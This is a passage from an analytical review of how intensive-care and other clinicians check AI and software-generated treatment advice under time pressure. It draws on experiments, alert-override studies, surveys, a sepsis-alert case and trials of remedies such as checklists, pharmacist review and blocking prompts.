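Students who did not look up the relevant drug made more errors. With faulty software, they were more likely to miss the dangerous order and to withhold the safe drug that had set off a false alert. This alone does not prove that looking up drugs prevents errors, since careful students may be better prescribers anyway. The comparison between working with and without the software does not depend on who was careful, because each student did both. Significantly fewer students looked up the dangerous drug when the software had failed to flag it than when they had no software, apparently because the lack of an alert reassured them.

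When the software correctly flagged the dangerous drug, by contrast, students looked it up about as often as they did without software. An alert prompts the prescriber to check by naming a drug and linking to its reference, and that prompt is absent when the software misses a danger. For the same reason, an ICU physician may be more likely to check a surprising dose than to wonder why the software has not suggested a change.

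Software also reduced the share of their time that students spent reading references. In cases where they opened a reference, that share was 34% without software, 26.6% with faulty alerts and 18.2% with correct alerts. Students who resisted a false alert had spent more of their time reading than those who followed it (29.7% against 23.6%).

Students who checked the drug reference often still made the wrong decision. Of those who opened the reference for the dangerous drug while using faulty software, 46% prescribed it anyway. About the same share of those who opened the reference for a falsely flagged drug still withheld it, although the text contradicted the alert. Without software, 35% of the students who opened the right page missed the danger, so automation bias explains only some of these failures. In the other cases, students may have skimmed the page or failed to connect a warning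 on it with a condition in the patient's history.

The longer cases show how a bigger task can thin out checking even with no clock. The simple cases asked for three prescriptions and took a median of 2 minutes 45 seconds. The complex ones asked for eight and took 5 minutes 25 seconds. Students spent 33.6% of their time on references in the simple cases and 19.5% in the complex ones. Multiplying these shares by the median times gives a rough idea of the reading time:

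simple: 0.336 × 165 seconds ≈ 55 seconds, or 18 seconds per drug

complex: 0.195 × 325 seconds ≈ 63 seconds, or 8 seconds per drug

The students read for about a minute in both kinds of case, although the complex cases had more than twice as many drugs to look up. Nobody had told them to hurry. An ICU patient can easily be receiving more than eight drugs, and a clinician who gives the whole list a fixed amount of attention will check each drug less thoroughly as the list grows.

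Yet this reduced checking did not lead to more automation errors. With faulty software, students missed the dangerous order in 79% of simple cases and 75% of complex ones, and withheld the safe drug in 69% of simple cases and 64% of complex ones. They were also about as likely to open the relevant reference in both. Error rates may already have been too high for added complexity to raise them much. Without software, students missed nearly half the dangerous orders in both kinds of case, so Lyell and colleagues suspect that the complex cases were not hard enough to make a difference.

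The interruptions made no significant difference to either kind of error, but they may also have been too mild a test. The half-finished prescription was still on the screen when students returned, so they could pick up where they had left off. A physician called away from a chart to a cardiac arrest might return 40 minutes later to find that the patient's condition has changed. The interruptions also came only while students were viewing drug information, and the analysis left out cases without an interruption, so it can't show how interruptions affect someone who wasn't already checking.

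A second analysis of the same experiment challenges the idea that overload is the main cause of skipped checks. Students who missed dangerous orders had experienced a lower mental load than those who caught them. The most likely explanation is that checking takes mental effort and the students who missed the orders did less of it. If so, a clinician who finds an AI-assisted decision easy may have skipped the check, and more time will help only if staff spend it on checking.

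### What carries over to intensive care

None of these experiments timed intensive care staff while they accepted or rejected AI advice about a drug. The trauma study comes closest. Its analysis included four critical care physicians, but the decisions were about blood and surgery. Mastrianni and colleagues describe research on AI support in time-critical events as limited.

Hurried ICU clinicians will probably often commit to a decision before they have all the facts, because trained trauma clinicians did so even when they had time to spare. They will probably also give somewhat more weight to advice that is already on the screen when they start, since both the pathologists and the lay participants did. The size of that shift is much less certain. The pathologists relied on the advice only slightly more, which may have been partly sensible, while Swaroop and colleagues' participants followed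 bad advice nearly 50% more often.

The time pressure also differs. A countdown lasts seconds and affects one decision, whereas an ICU physician may make small decisions all night and face the hardest one near the end. However, clinicians can adjust many ICU treatments after starting them. A pathologist's estimate goes into a report, but a nurse can turn down a noradrenaline infusion a few minutes after it turns out to be too high. Skipping the first check therefore matters less for an infusion, provided that someone checks again, than for a full dose of an anticoagulant, which clinicians cannot withdraw once it is given.

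A direct test would be feasible but would need many physicians. In the untimed simulation at Imperial College, physicians stopped 83% of unsafe recommendations. If a time limit cut that to 70%, researchers would need about 160 unsafe recommendations with the limit and 160 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, by the standard formula for comparing two proportions. With two unsafe recommendations per physician, each group would need about 80 physicians. The Imperial study had 38 in total. Testing each physician both with and without the limit would reduce the number needed, but physicians might carry their hurried habits into the untimed cases, as Swaroop and colleagues' participants did.

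## Records and reports from practice

Checking is harder to study on a working unit than in an experiment, where the researcher knows which recommendation is wrong and can watch what a clinician does with it. On the unit, nobody knows this in advance, and a ten-second look at the patient usually goes unrecorded. Evidence from practice therefore comes from staff who describe what they did or would do, and from data that hospital software stored for other purposes.

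### A sepsis alert and a dialysis catheter

Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* (2026) describes a case from an emergency department in Henderson, Nevada. Adam Hart, a nurse at St. Rose Dominican Hospital, was helping out there a few years ago when an elderly woman arrived by ambulance with dangerously low blood pressure. He was still listening to the ambulance report when a sepsis flag appeared in the hospital's electronic system. The charge nurse told him to put her in a room immediately, take her vital signs and start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required.

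When Hart examined the woman, he saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. He warned that her kidneys could not handle a routine volume of fluid and that the fluid might end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to give it anyway because of the alert, and Hart refused. A physician who overheard the argument ordered dopamine, which raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

Hart caught the problem by looking at the patient for signs that another organ was failing. He did not need a test result or an explanation from the software. The alert may have been right about sepsis. The instruction to give fluid came from the protocol, so a more accurate alert would not necessarily have prevented it.

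The protocol's urgency made it harder for him to check the recommendation, because he was told to give fluid before he had examined her. Checking after that meant delaying an urgent treatment and defying a colleague. He saw the catheter within moments, but the treatment changed only because he was willing to refuse and a physician happened to be within earshot. Physicians in the Imperial College simulation, by contrast, could ask for a second opinion at any time.

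This is one nurse's account of an event several years earlier. The hospital would not comment, and the article does not name the alert's developer, so it is unclear whether the software had any record of the dialysis. Scientific American also did not report whether the woman had sepsis or what happened to her. A small amount of fluid might have been safe, and dopamine is not the usual first choice in septic shock. The case is good evidence that a bedside check can change a decision, but weaker evidence that this check prevented an injury.

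The public AI Incident Database also lists the case, but its entry, *AI enters the exam room* (2026), is not a second source because it reprints the same article, under a heading that calls the alert "purportedly" AI-generated. Stories like this one reach reporters because somebody noticed the problem. A nurse who gives the fluid without seeing the catheter may never connect the patient's later breathlessness with the alert, so published cases cannot show how often the check fails.

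Other nurses in the article described the burden of checking. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse in Modesto, California, estimated that about half the alerts from a central monitoring team were false. Hospital policy requires bedside staff to evaluate every alert, which takes them away from patients they already know to be at high risk. His employer, Kaiser Permanente, said that it tests and monitors its systems rigorously and that care teams make the decisions.

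Nurses on a bone marrow transplant unit at UC Davis Health tried a chest sensor that tracked heart rate, temperature and breathing. Melissa Beebe, a nurse there and a union representative, found its alerts too vague because they flagged a change in vital signs without giving specifics. A nurse who doesn't know which value changed must reassess the whole patient. The hospital piloted the sensor for about a year and decided against it because the alerts offered no clear advantage over existing monitoring.

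### How often overriding a medication alert is right

Medication alerts offer far more data than individual stories. The software records whether the clinician changed the order or overrode the alert, and reviewers can later judge whether that was reasonable. Unlike AI treatment recommendations, which propose what to order, most of these alerts follow fixed rules and warn about an order the clinician has already written. According to *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients*, a German-language review, ICU staff override about 90% of interaction alerts, and about 84% of these overrides seem appropriate because the alerts are minor.

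Wong and colleagues (2018) conducted an early prospective study of this kind in six ICUs at one Boston hospital. Two pharmacists independently reviewed 2,448 overridden alerts from 2016 and 2017 and judged 81.6% of the overrides appropriate. Many of the alerts were wrong or irrelevant for reasons a prescriber could see at once. When a clinician replaced one anticoagulant with another, the software often treated the first as still active and warned about giving both. About half the overridden kidney alerts concerned electrolytes such as potassium, and 88 of roughly 300 appeared in patients whose acute kidney injury was already improving.

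The remaining overrides were more dangerous. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a systematic review, reports the study's rates of adverse drug events (injuries from a medication) for each type of alert.

| Type of alert | Events per 100 inappropriate overrides | Events per 100 appropriate overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 11.5 | 0.6 |
| Drug interaction | 11.4 | 2.0 |
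| Dose | 17.6 | 11.1 |
| Drug unsuitable for older patients | 11.1 | 0 |
| Kidney function | 30.8 | 0 |
| Overall, as published | 16.5 | 2.74 |

The published overall rates match unweighted averages across the five alert types. For inappropriate overrides, (11.5 + 11.4 + 17.6 + 11.1 + 30.8) / 5 = 16.5. An unweighted average counts kidney alerts as much as interaction alerts, although interactions made up nearly three-quarters of the overrides. The interaction rates, 11.4 and 2.0, are therefore a better guide to the typical case, and they still differ almost sixfold. The high rate for kidney alerts is consistent with the danger of misjudging clearance, but it is probably based on very few patients, because the study found only 56 adverse events.

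Reviewers classed 52 of the 56 as possible rather than definite effects of the drug. The most common was a long QT interval, a delay in the heart's electrical recovery that can lead to a dangerous rhythm but often causes no symptoms. In the worst case, a patient's QT interval was already 535 milliseconds on admission, above the study's danger threshold of 500. A clinician overrode an interaction alert and added trazodone, a sedating antidepressant, to the patient's HIV drug. The patient was also receiving an antipsychotic. The patient's heart stopped, and the patient died a few days later. The drugs may not have been the cause, but checking the admission electrocardiogram would have revealed the risk.

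PSNet's *Evaluation of harm associated with high dose-range clinical decision support overrides* summarises a later study of ICU alerts for doses above a set maximum, in which reviewers judged almost 90% of overrides appropriate. Insulin was the drug most often involved, which makes sense because some patients need unusually large doses. The systematic review cites separate work on dose alerts by Wong and colleagues, which found 5.0 adverse events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 1.3 per 100 appropriate ones.

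Irrelevant alerts may still weaken attention to the important ones. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) reports override rates above 90% in some settings and notes that false alerts can make overriding a habit. A Dutch trial in nine ICUs tested whether it would help to show physicians only the alerts for high-risk drug combinations. Among 9,887 patients, the number of such combinations received fell by 12–14%, according to the German-language review. Staff also properly monitored more of the high-risk combinations they did use. Four of the nine units had no interaction alerts before the trial, so part of the benefit may have come from adding alerts rather than removing irrelevant ones.

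### Why an override rate does not measure verification

Suppose 80 of 100 alerts are irrelevant. If a physician overrides all 100 without reading them, 80% of those overrides will be appropriate, close to the rate in the Boston study. If a second physician checks every alert and overrides only the irrelevant ones, the override rate will be 80%. Both figures are 80%, although the first physician checked nothing and missed all 20 important warnings.

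The German-language review's ICU figures for the override rate and the share of overrides that were appropriate allow a rough estimate of how many valid warnings staff heed. If both rates applied to the same 100 alerts, staff would override 90, about 76 of them appropriately and 14 inappropriately. Even if all ten accepted alerts were valid, staff would have heeded only ten of 24 valid warnings, or about 40%. The true figure could be quite different because the two rates come from different sets of alerts. Staff may also have checked some of the 14 wrongly overridden alerts carefully and reached the wrong conclusion.

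Comparing settings by their override rates can be misleading. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* examined 4,120 kidney alerts over three years. Prescribers overrode 78.2% of them, a lower rate than ICU staff's for interaction alerts, but reviewers judged only 85 of 289 sampled overrides (29.4%) appropriate. The lower override rate therefore doesn't show that the outpatient prescribers were more careful. Differences in patients, alerts and review criteria could explain much of the gap between the settings, and override rates don't capture these differences.

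Accepting an alert doesn't prove that a physician checked it. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, many physicians who had changed an order after an alert later prescribed the original drug again, so the researchers counted an identical prescription within 48 hours as an override. Some of those physicians may have consulted a colleague or looked at a new blood result before reordering, and others may just have found a way around the alert, but the prescription is the same in both cases.

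The reasons that clinicians enter for overrides add little. The most common in the Boston study was "Will monitor", but only allergy alerts required a reason. The record can sometimes show whether anyone prepared for that monitoring. Of 41 overridden dose alerts, mostly for sedatives such as lorazepam, only 18 had orders that specified when the nurse should withhold the drug, for instance if blood pressure was low. The other patients may still have been monitored closely, as ICU patients usually are.

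Override data also come from medication alerts, which involve a different kind of decision from AI treatment recommendations. A hurried clinician can often dismiss an alert and keep the original order, but the quickest response to a suggested dose may be to accept it. The same clinician could therefore ignore most alerts and accept most recommendations without checking either, so high override rates don't show that clinicians have a healthy scepticism about a hospital's AI.

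### What logs from deployed AI show

No published audit logs appear to show which data ICU staff opened or measured before acting on an AI treatment recommendation. Such logs would need to link the recommendation to what staff did next, such as viewing the creatinine trend, repeating a blood sample or changing the proposed dose. The override studies record the final action, and trials of deployed AI have mainly measured patient outcomes.

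The largest relevant trial tested a warning system that does not recommend treatment. *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024) randomly assigned 74 hospital units in the north-eastern United States to the system or usual care. The 37 units with the system included nine ICUs. Nurses, physicians and other prescribers saw a green, yellow or red icon beside each patient's name, updated every hour, and could double-click it for details of the prediction.

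The units with the system had 181 deaths among 33,024 hospital stays, compared with 265 among 27,869 under usual care. The adjusted risk of death was 35.6% lower with the system (hazard ratio 0.644, 95% confidence interval 0.532 to 0.778). Unplanned transfers to intensive care were 24.9% more common with the system, perhaps because staff recognised deterioration and moved patients sooner. The usual-care group included 12 ICUs and the system group nine, which would tend to raise deaths under usual care, but the analysis adjusted for time in intensive care.

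These results suggest that the icon changed care, but they don't show whether staff checked what it displayed. None of the trial's primary or secondary outcomes measured how often staff opened the details or examined the patient. Even a count of double-clicks would be hard to interpret, because it would include a physician who opens the details and returns to other work but miss a nurse who does a better check by going straight to the patient after seeing a red icon.

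Checking is also harder because the system calculates risk from the pattern of nurses' documentation. It uses this pattern because worried nurses tend to observe patients more closely and record more. If a nurse reports feeling uneasy about a patient and the icon then turns red, a physician may think that two separate sources agree, even though the nurse's own charting may have turned the icon red.

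The study of the Johns Hopkins sepsis alert has a related gap, because readers cannot tell from a recorded response whether the clinician looked for another cause of the abnormal results. A clinician who responded quickly could have already examined the patient or could have decided to trust the alert. Trials can show whether patients benefit without settling this question. That may be enough for a hospital choosing a system, but not for predicting what staff will do when the system is wrong.

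### What clinicians say they check

Intensive care nurses describe checking AI output much as Hart did. *Working With AI and Robotic Systems While Preserving Clinical Judgement, Professional Accountability* (Sengul, Yilmaz Akyaz and colleagues, 2026) reports on seven online focus groups with 38 ICU nurses from two Istanbul hospitals. The nurses discussed five invented scenarios, including one in which the AI gave a persuasive but misleading recommendation.

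The nurses said they would compare the AI's output with the monitor, then with the patient. One would first check the monitor's numbers, since they could be wrong too, and reassess whether the patient needed the treatment. Another would ignore a prompt about a lesser problem if the patient's circulation might be about to fail. A third said that nurses already question doctors' orders and could not accept an AI's advice more readily than a doctor's. Several said checking was also a matter of legal responsibility, because the nurse would be to blame if unquestioned advice harmed someone.

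These answers cover most of the checks that matter, but they are largely predictions, because 35 of the 38 nurses had never or rarely used AI for clinical problems in the ICU. The nurses were also speaking in front of colleagues, to facilitators who were mostly clinical nurses, and few people would admit in that setting to accepting a dose without checking it. Sengul and colleagues warn that the answers do not show how nurses would act in practice.

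Although cautious, the nurses were happy to let AI take over routine work as long as nurses stayed in control, and they counted drug dose calculations as routine. But a calculation based on an old creatinine value looks as routine as a correct one, and someone who regards the task as clerical may check the arithmetic without checking the inputs.

People who use AI regularly report less complete checking. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 126 physicians, nurses and public health specialists at a Romanian hospital. Fifty-six of them used AI at least weekly to write or edit clinical documents, mostly referral letters and discharge summaries. On average, these users said they checked 70.3% of the AI's documents line by line before adding them to the record. The survey did not cover treatment recommendations, and few such documents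 need to be finished within minutes.

Of the 56 users, 36 had found at least one error that could have affected a patient's diagnosis, treatment, follow-up or safety, such as a wrong dose. More users had probably received a document with such an error, because people rarely find errors in documents they don't check. Users who had found an error reported checking 74.1% of documents, compared with 63.5% for the rest. Finding an error may have made them more careful, or they may have found it because they were already checking more thoroughly.

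Users who trusted the AI's accuracy more tended to check less (correlation −0.31), though the survey cannot show which came first. Stoiacovici and colleagues note that experienced users might sensibly focus on the documents most likely to contain errors. Survey answers vary widely by group and task. *The Verification Gap* (Sajjad, Mirza and colleagues, 2026), a survey of academic work in Pakistan, found that 59.2% of respondents usually did not verify AI output at all.

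### Comparing the accounts with the records

The focus groups and the Romanian survey both rely on self-report, and respondents have reasons to describe themselves as careful. Even if the Romanian users do check 70% of documents, as they estimated, they could still miss errors in the documents they check. In Lyell and colleagues' experiment, 46% of the students who opened the relevant drug reference while using faulty software still prescribed the dangerous drug. If checking an AI-written document failed equally often, users would catch about 38% of the errors (0.70 × 0.54). The tasks are different, so the true share could be well above or below that. Reading every line of a discharge summary, however, will not reveal a missing allergy unless the reader consults the chart.

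Records have the opposite weakness. They can confirm that an action took place, but they miss much of what the nurses described.

| Check | What a hospital record could show | What it would not show |
|---|---|---|
| Right patient | A scan of the wristband | Whether the AI used that patient's data |
| Current inputs | Results viewed; a new sample taken after the advice | Whether anyone compared the result with the recommendation |
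| Other conditions | Allergy list, medications or history opened | Whether the clinician noticed the relevant entry |
| State of the patient | A charted examination or a new set of vital signs | A brief look, or a question to the nurse |
| Final decision | Advice accepted, changed or refused, and when | The reason, unless someone recorded it honestly |

Hart's check belongs in the fourth row and might have left no trace. A later reviewer could have found a sepsis alert, no fluid and an order for dopamine, but no explanation for the departure from protocol. An audit of protocol compliance could have counted the decision as a failure. The reviewer would have learned about the catheter only by asking Hart or finding a note that mentioned it.

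The time between advice and order is easy to measure but hard to interpret. A physician who signs an order three seconds after a recommendation appears has had no time to open the chart in between, but may have examined the patient a minute earlier and compared the dose from memory, as the eye-tracking evidence suggests physicians did at Imperial. A ten-minute gap is equally ambiguous, since the physician may have spent it with another patient.

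A new measurement is stronger evidence of a check. If an AI recommends vasopressin based on a six-hour-old lactate, and the physician orders a fresh sample and waits for the result before deciding, the record contains a check that could have changed the decision. But ICU staff also take many samples on a fixed schedule, so some would come after a recommendation by coincidence. To distinguish checks from routine samples, researchers would have to compare how often staff repeat the test with and without the advice on screen, and test whether they repeat it more often when the old value is wrong.

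## Tests of remedies: prompts, checklists, second checks and legal rules

Hospitals can encourage checking by changing what the software shows, who reviews an order or how staff train. Much of the best evidence on these remedies comes from trials with other aims, such as preventing orders for the wrong patient or missed steps in an operating-theatre emergency. Most of the trials that used AI advice took place outside intensive care.

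### Asking for a decision before showing advice

Software can hide its recommendation until the clinician has entered a plan, which gives the clinician something to compare it with. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this design and two others with 199 members of the public. Some had to decide before seeing the AI's advice, some had to request it, and some had to wait for it. Together, the three designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, but did not eliminate it. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, so a hospital that chooses a display by staff survey may reject a more effective one.

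With timers running in Swaroop and colleagues' experiment with imaginary aliens, answering first cut the share of bad recommendations that people followed from 59% to 44% but added 14 seconds per case. Since 40% of the recommendations were bad, answering first prevented about six bad choices per 100 cases (0.40 × 0.15) and took 1,400 extra seconds, or roughly four minutes for each bad choice avoided. If only 5% of recommendations were bad and the effect stayed the same, avoiding each bad choice would take about 31 minutes.

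Every physician in the Imperial College simulation chose doses before seeing the AI's advice. With no comparison group, the study can't show whether choosing first caused the high rate of stopping unsafe doses. Committing to a plan first may also lead clinicians to dismiss good advice, as the paediatric trauma clinicians often did.

Asking first makes little sense for a sepsis alert about a patient nobody suspected of having sepsis. The software could still show the alert at once and hold back the suggested treatment until someone has seen the patient.

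### Showing the facts that could rule the advice out

A dose recommendation could appear with the two or three facts most likely to make it wrong, for example "creatinine 1.4, up from 1.0 this morning; no urine for three hours", so the clinician doesn't have to search for them. Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko (2026), in *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI*, recommend keeping stable facts, such as allergies, separate from recent events, because the two go out of date at different rates. They also recommend replacing old values instead of adding new ones alongside them, since the value that matters can be hard to find in a long summary. Their paper is a design proposal without trial results.

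Experiments suggest that pointing out a conflict works better than only displaying data. In the study by Lyell and colleagues, correct alerts helped students catch most of the dangerous orders. In the trauma experiment, a summary of findings that left clinicians to spot problems themselves brought no clear improvement. The closest test in intensive care is the small think-aloud study with the heart valve flag.

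This remedy has a risk too. If the screen usually shows the facts that count against a dose, a clinician may take a blank space to mean that there are none. An allergy nobody recorded would then look the same as no allergy. "Allergies: not recorded" is more useful than a blank, because staff then know to ask about allergies.

### Checklists at the bedside and on rounds

*Simulation-Based Trial of Surgical-Crisis Checklists* (Arriaga and colleagues, 2013) tested checklists for emergencies such as cardiac arrest and massive bleeding. Seventeen operating-theatre teams worked through 106 simulated crises, some with checklists and some from memory. They missed 6% of the key steps with checklists and 23% without. A short list can therefore help people in a hurry, but none of the steps involved judging advice from software.

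A much larger trial in intensive care was less encouraging. In *Effect of a Quality Improvement Intervention With Daily Round Checklists, Goal Setting, and Clinician Prompting on Mortality of Critically Ill Patients*, the CHECKLIST-ICU investigators (2016) randomly assigned 118 Brazilian ICUs to a daily checklist with goals and reminders or to usual care. Among 6,761 patients, 32.9% died in hospital in the checklist group and 34.8% under usual care. After adjustment, there was no sign of a benefit (odds ratio 1.02, 95% interval 0.82 to 1.26). This result is compatible with that of Arriaga and colleagues, who counted missed steps, because a checklist can reduce missed steps without changing how many patients die.

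A checklist for AI advice would probably work better if each answer led to an action. In the fatal overload case that SHOT described, completing the checklist did not change what staff gave the patient. Length also matters, because a two-minute checklist would take almost half of the 4.3 minutes per patient that German units reported for rounds.

### Review by a pharmacist or senior clinician

A pharmacist on the ward round can question an order before anyone gives the drug. *Pharmacist Participation on Physician Rounds and Adverse Drug Events in the Intensive Care Unit* (Leape et al., 1999) tested this in a Boston ICU. Preventable drug injuries caused by prescribing fell by two-thirds, from 10.4 to 3.5 per 1,000 patient-days, but hardly changed in a comparison unit. Physicians accepted 362 of the pharmacist's 366 recommendations about orders. The study was not randomised and predates AI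 advice, but it measured injuries to ICU patients, which few of the newer experiments do.

The emergency department trial in the sepsis guideline showed that involving the pharmacist doesn't have to delay urgent treatment. It tested the alert and the pharmacist together, so it can't show how many errors the pharmacist caught.

Reviewing every recommendation would take a lot of time. If a unit has 20 patients and its software makes ten recommendations a day for each, a reviewer spending two minutes on each recommendation would need 400 minutes a day, nearly seven hours. Reviewing only the riskiest tenth would take 40 minutes. Zabolotnii and colleagues suggest a similar approach in which fixed rules and cheaper models screen first, stronger models judge the doubtful cases, and people see only those that remain unresolved or carry high risk. However, people would never see the errors that the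 screening misses.

Another drawback of senior review is the wait for the senior, which the Imperial simulation did not include. Any second reviewer adds little protection if they read the same outdated result as the first.

### Training people to expect errors

Teng, Tsuei and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating adaptive expertise in critical care*, propose an "AI sign-out drill" for ICU teams. Team members trace the main claims in an AI-written patient summary to the source data, look for what is missing and decide what would make them stop and call for help. The researchers worry most about errors in summaries that read smoothly, such as the omission of a rising vasopressor requirement. They report no trial of the drill.

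Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) tested part of this idea in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, in which 24 people managed faults in a simulated control system with an automated aid. Those who had seen the aid fail during training checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly, but some still followed a wrong diagnosis. The AI course in the GPT-4o trial also did not fully protect physicians from planted mistakes.

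Training takes no time at the bedside, but staff need time to attend it. *Challenges and Limitations of Human Oversight in Ethical Artificial Intelligence Implementation* (van Voorst, 2024) draws on roundtables with 121 doctors and nurses. A Dutch cardiologist told van Voorst that colleagues attended courses to tick a box while thinking about the next patient. She also cites a study of judges who were supposed to read the case file before comparing their view with an AI's. Under heavy time pressure, they often followed the AI without reading the file. Training them to read files more carefully would not have given them the time to do so.

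### Blocking an order until someone enters a value

A blocking prompt, or hard stop, prevents an order from going through until the clinician completes a task. In *Understanding and Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders* (2013), Adelman and colleagues randomly assigned more than 4,000 clinicians to one of two prompts or to none. Clicking to confirm the patient's identity lowered the odds of a wrong-patient order by 16%. Typing the patient's initials, sex and age lowered them by 40% and added about seven seconds. Typing may work better because it is harder to do without looking at the patient's details.

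The main objection to blocking an order is that it can delay treatment a patient needs immediately. *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction* (Strom and colleagues, 2010) reports this problem in a randomised trial at two Philadelphia hospitals. The alert nearly blocked clinicians from ordering warfarin together with an antibiotic that strengthens its effect. Clinicians dropped the order after 57% of these alerts, compared with 14% in the control group. But four patients waited longer for a drug they needed, two for the antibiotic and two for warfarin, and the researchers ended the trial early.

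The four delays amount to about 2% of the 194 blocking alerts. Whether that was too many depends on how much bleeding the alert prevented, which the trial could not establish. The trial did show that a very effective block can still be unsafe, because its designers had not foreseen every patient who needed both drugs.

Blocks also encourage workarounds. If an order requires a recent creatinine value, a hurried clinician may type in yesterday's, and the record will show a check that never took place. Others may order a different drug that has no prompt, or ask a colleague to enter the order. Some of the physicians who changed an order after a medication alert and soon reordered the original drug may also have been getting around the alert.

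These problems are reasons to use few blocks and design them carefully. Software can fetch the creatinine result and its time from the laboratory system, so that staff confirm only what the software can't retrieve. An emergency button can release the first dose at once and send the order for review afterwards. Staff would press it in some cases that aren't emergencies, so the hospital would have to check how often this happens and why. A block is easiest to justify when a mistake can't be reversed and staff can answer in seconds, as with the patient's identity.

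None of the trials combined AI advice, real intensive care patients and a time limit.

| Remedy | With AI or automated advice | In intensive care | Under time pressure | Cost in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide before seeing advice | Yes, members of the public | Imperial simulation, no comparison group | Yes, members of the public | 3 to 14 seconds per case |
| Show relevant facts | Yes | Small think-aloud study | Trauma experiment | No measurable slowing in trauma |
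| Checklist | No | Yes, daily rounds | Simulated theatre crises | Depends on length |
| Pharmacist review | No, apart from a sepsis flag | Yes, not randomised | Emergency department | Pharmacist's time |
| Senior review | Imperial simulation, no comparison group | Simulation only | No | Waiting for the senior |
| Blocking prompt | No | Not studied separately | No | About 7 seconds; some treatment delays |
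| Experience of failures in training | Yes, control-system simulation | No | Not varied | Training time only |

### A rule for checking first

Whether to check before acting or act at once depends on how likely the advice is to be wrong and how much the delay would hurt. As a first approximation, checking comes first when

chance the advice is unsafe × chance the check detects it × harm avoided > minutes needed × harm per minute of delay

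Suppose 5% of recommendations are unsafe, a check detects 80% of those, and catching one avoids 10 units of harm on an arbitrary scale. The check then prevents 0.05 × 0.80 × 10 = 0.4 units of harm per recommendation on average. For a stable patient, delay might cause 0.02 units of harm a minute, so a two-minute check would cause 0.04 units and is clearly worthwhile. For a patient in shock, delay might cause 0.5 units a minute, so the same check would cause 1.0 unit, more than twice the harm it prevents.

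A two-minute check is worthwhile only if delay causes less than 0.2 units of harm a minute. For the patient in shock, the check would have to take less than 48 seconds (0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8 minutes). Doubling the chance of unsafe advice to 10%, which might be reasonable for a patient with several failing organs, would raise the benefit only to 0.8 units, still less than the 1.0 units of harm from a two-minute delay.

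Checks can also lead clinicians to reject sound advice. That adds a cost on the right-hand side:

chance the advice is sound × chance the check wrongly rejects it × harm of rejecting it

If the check wrongly rejects 10% of sound recommendations and each rejection causes 2 units of harm, the added harm is 0.95 × 0.10 × 2 = 0.19. The total harm for the stable patient is then 0.23, still below the benefit of 0.4. But physicians in the Imperial simulation stopped 29% of safe recommendations. If all of those stops were mistakes and each caused the same harm, the added harm would be 0.55, and checking would do more harm than good even if it took no time.

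That result overstates the harm of rejecting advice on most doses. A physician who rejects the software's noradrenaline rate will usually choose another reasonable one, so the harm is close to zero. The harm is larger when rejecting the advice means giving nothing, as with an antibiotic in septic shock. A clinician with doubts can also spend a few minutes repeating a measurement instead of rejecting the advice.

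The sums should count only minutes that hold up treatment, so a check finished while a nurse is drawing up the drug adds no harm from delay. They should also count only harm that a later check could no longer prevent. If a nurse watching the monitor would correct a wrong noradrenaline rate within a few minutes, checking first might avoid 1 unit of harm rather than 10. The benefit then falls to 0.04, the same as the harm from a two-minute delay for the stable patient. For a full dose of enoxaparin in someone who is bleeding, nearly all the harm still counts towards the benefit of checking first.

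Hospitals can use this calculation when planning which checks to require and for whom, but clinicians should not attempt it during an emergency. The hardest number to obtain is the share of the software's advice that is unsafe, which hospitals rarely know. The rule also treats each minute of delay as equally harmful, although the first five minutes of a haemorrhage may matter less than the next five.

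### Which checks software can run and which can wait

A check that software runs before the recommendation appears adds almost no delay, so the only drawback that matters is a false alarm. Such checks suit anything already in the record, such as allergies, interacting drugs, earlier reactions to heparin, a rising creatinine, or the age of each input. It makes little sense to spend a clinician's two minutes on these in an emergency if the software could have compared them an hour earlier. Zabolotnii and colleagues likewise base their design on fixed, rule-based logic because its behaviour is predictable and easy to audit.

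Clinicians should check at the bedside before treatment when the relevant fact may be missing from the record and the harm would be quick or permanent. Examples include checking for visible bleeding or a dialysis or epidural catheter, and reading the label on a blood bag. The nurse in Nevada who noticed a dialysis catheter made this kind of check. A ten-second look adds about 0.08 units of harm for the patient in shock (0.5 / 6). If there is a 1% chance that the advice is unsafe, and the look detects 90% of unsafe advice and avoids 10 units of harm each time, the average benefit is 0.09 units, so the look is just worthwhile even for this patient.

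Other checks, such as the exact creatinine clearance for vancomycin, can follow the first dose because their results mainly affect the second. However, clinicians may never return to them. If the first dose went out under an emergency release, software could hold the second for review, since a delay of a few minutes seldom matters at that point.

Whether a check comes before treatment or during it can depend on the patient's condition. Clinicians repeat a doubtful haemoglobin test before transfusing a stable patient, but if the patient is losing blood quickly, they have to repeat it during treatment.

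### US guidance on time-critical software

US law exempts clinical decision support software from regulation as a medical device if it meets four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work with medical information, and it must support a professional's decision rather than direct it. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets these conditions, though the guidance itself is not binding.

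The FDA says that software for a critical, time-sensitive decision fails the fourth condition, because the professional is unlikely to have enough time to review the basis for its advice. Failing the condition doesn't ban the software, but it means the FDA regulates it as a device instead of relying on the clinician's review as a reason to exempt it.

A sepsis alarm is one of the agency's examples of a device. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the document, includes other examples of devices and of software that can be exempt. Software that flags low potassium when someone prescribes digoxin, a heart drug, can be exempt, but software that assesses the likelihood of digoxin poisoning and indicates the antidote for patients at high risk is a device. A program that reads a hospital patient's daily blood results and lists several suitable intravenous fluids can also be exempt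 if it meets the condition on independent review.

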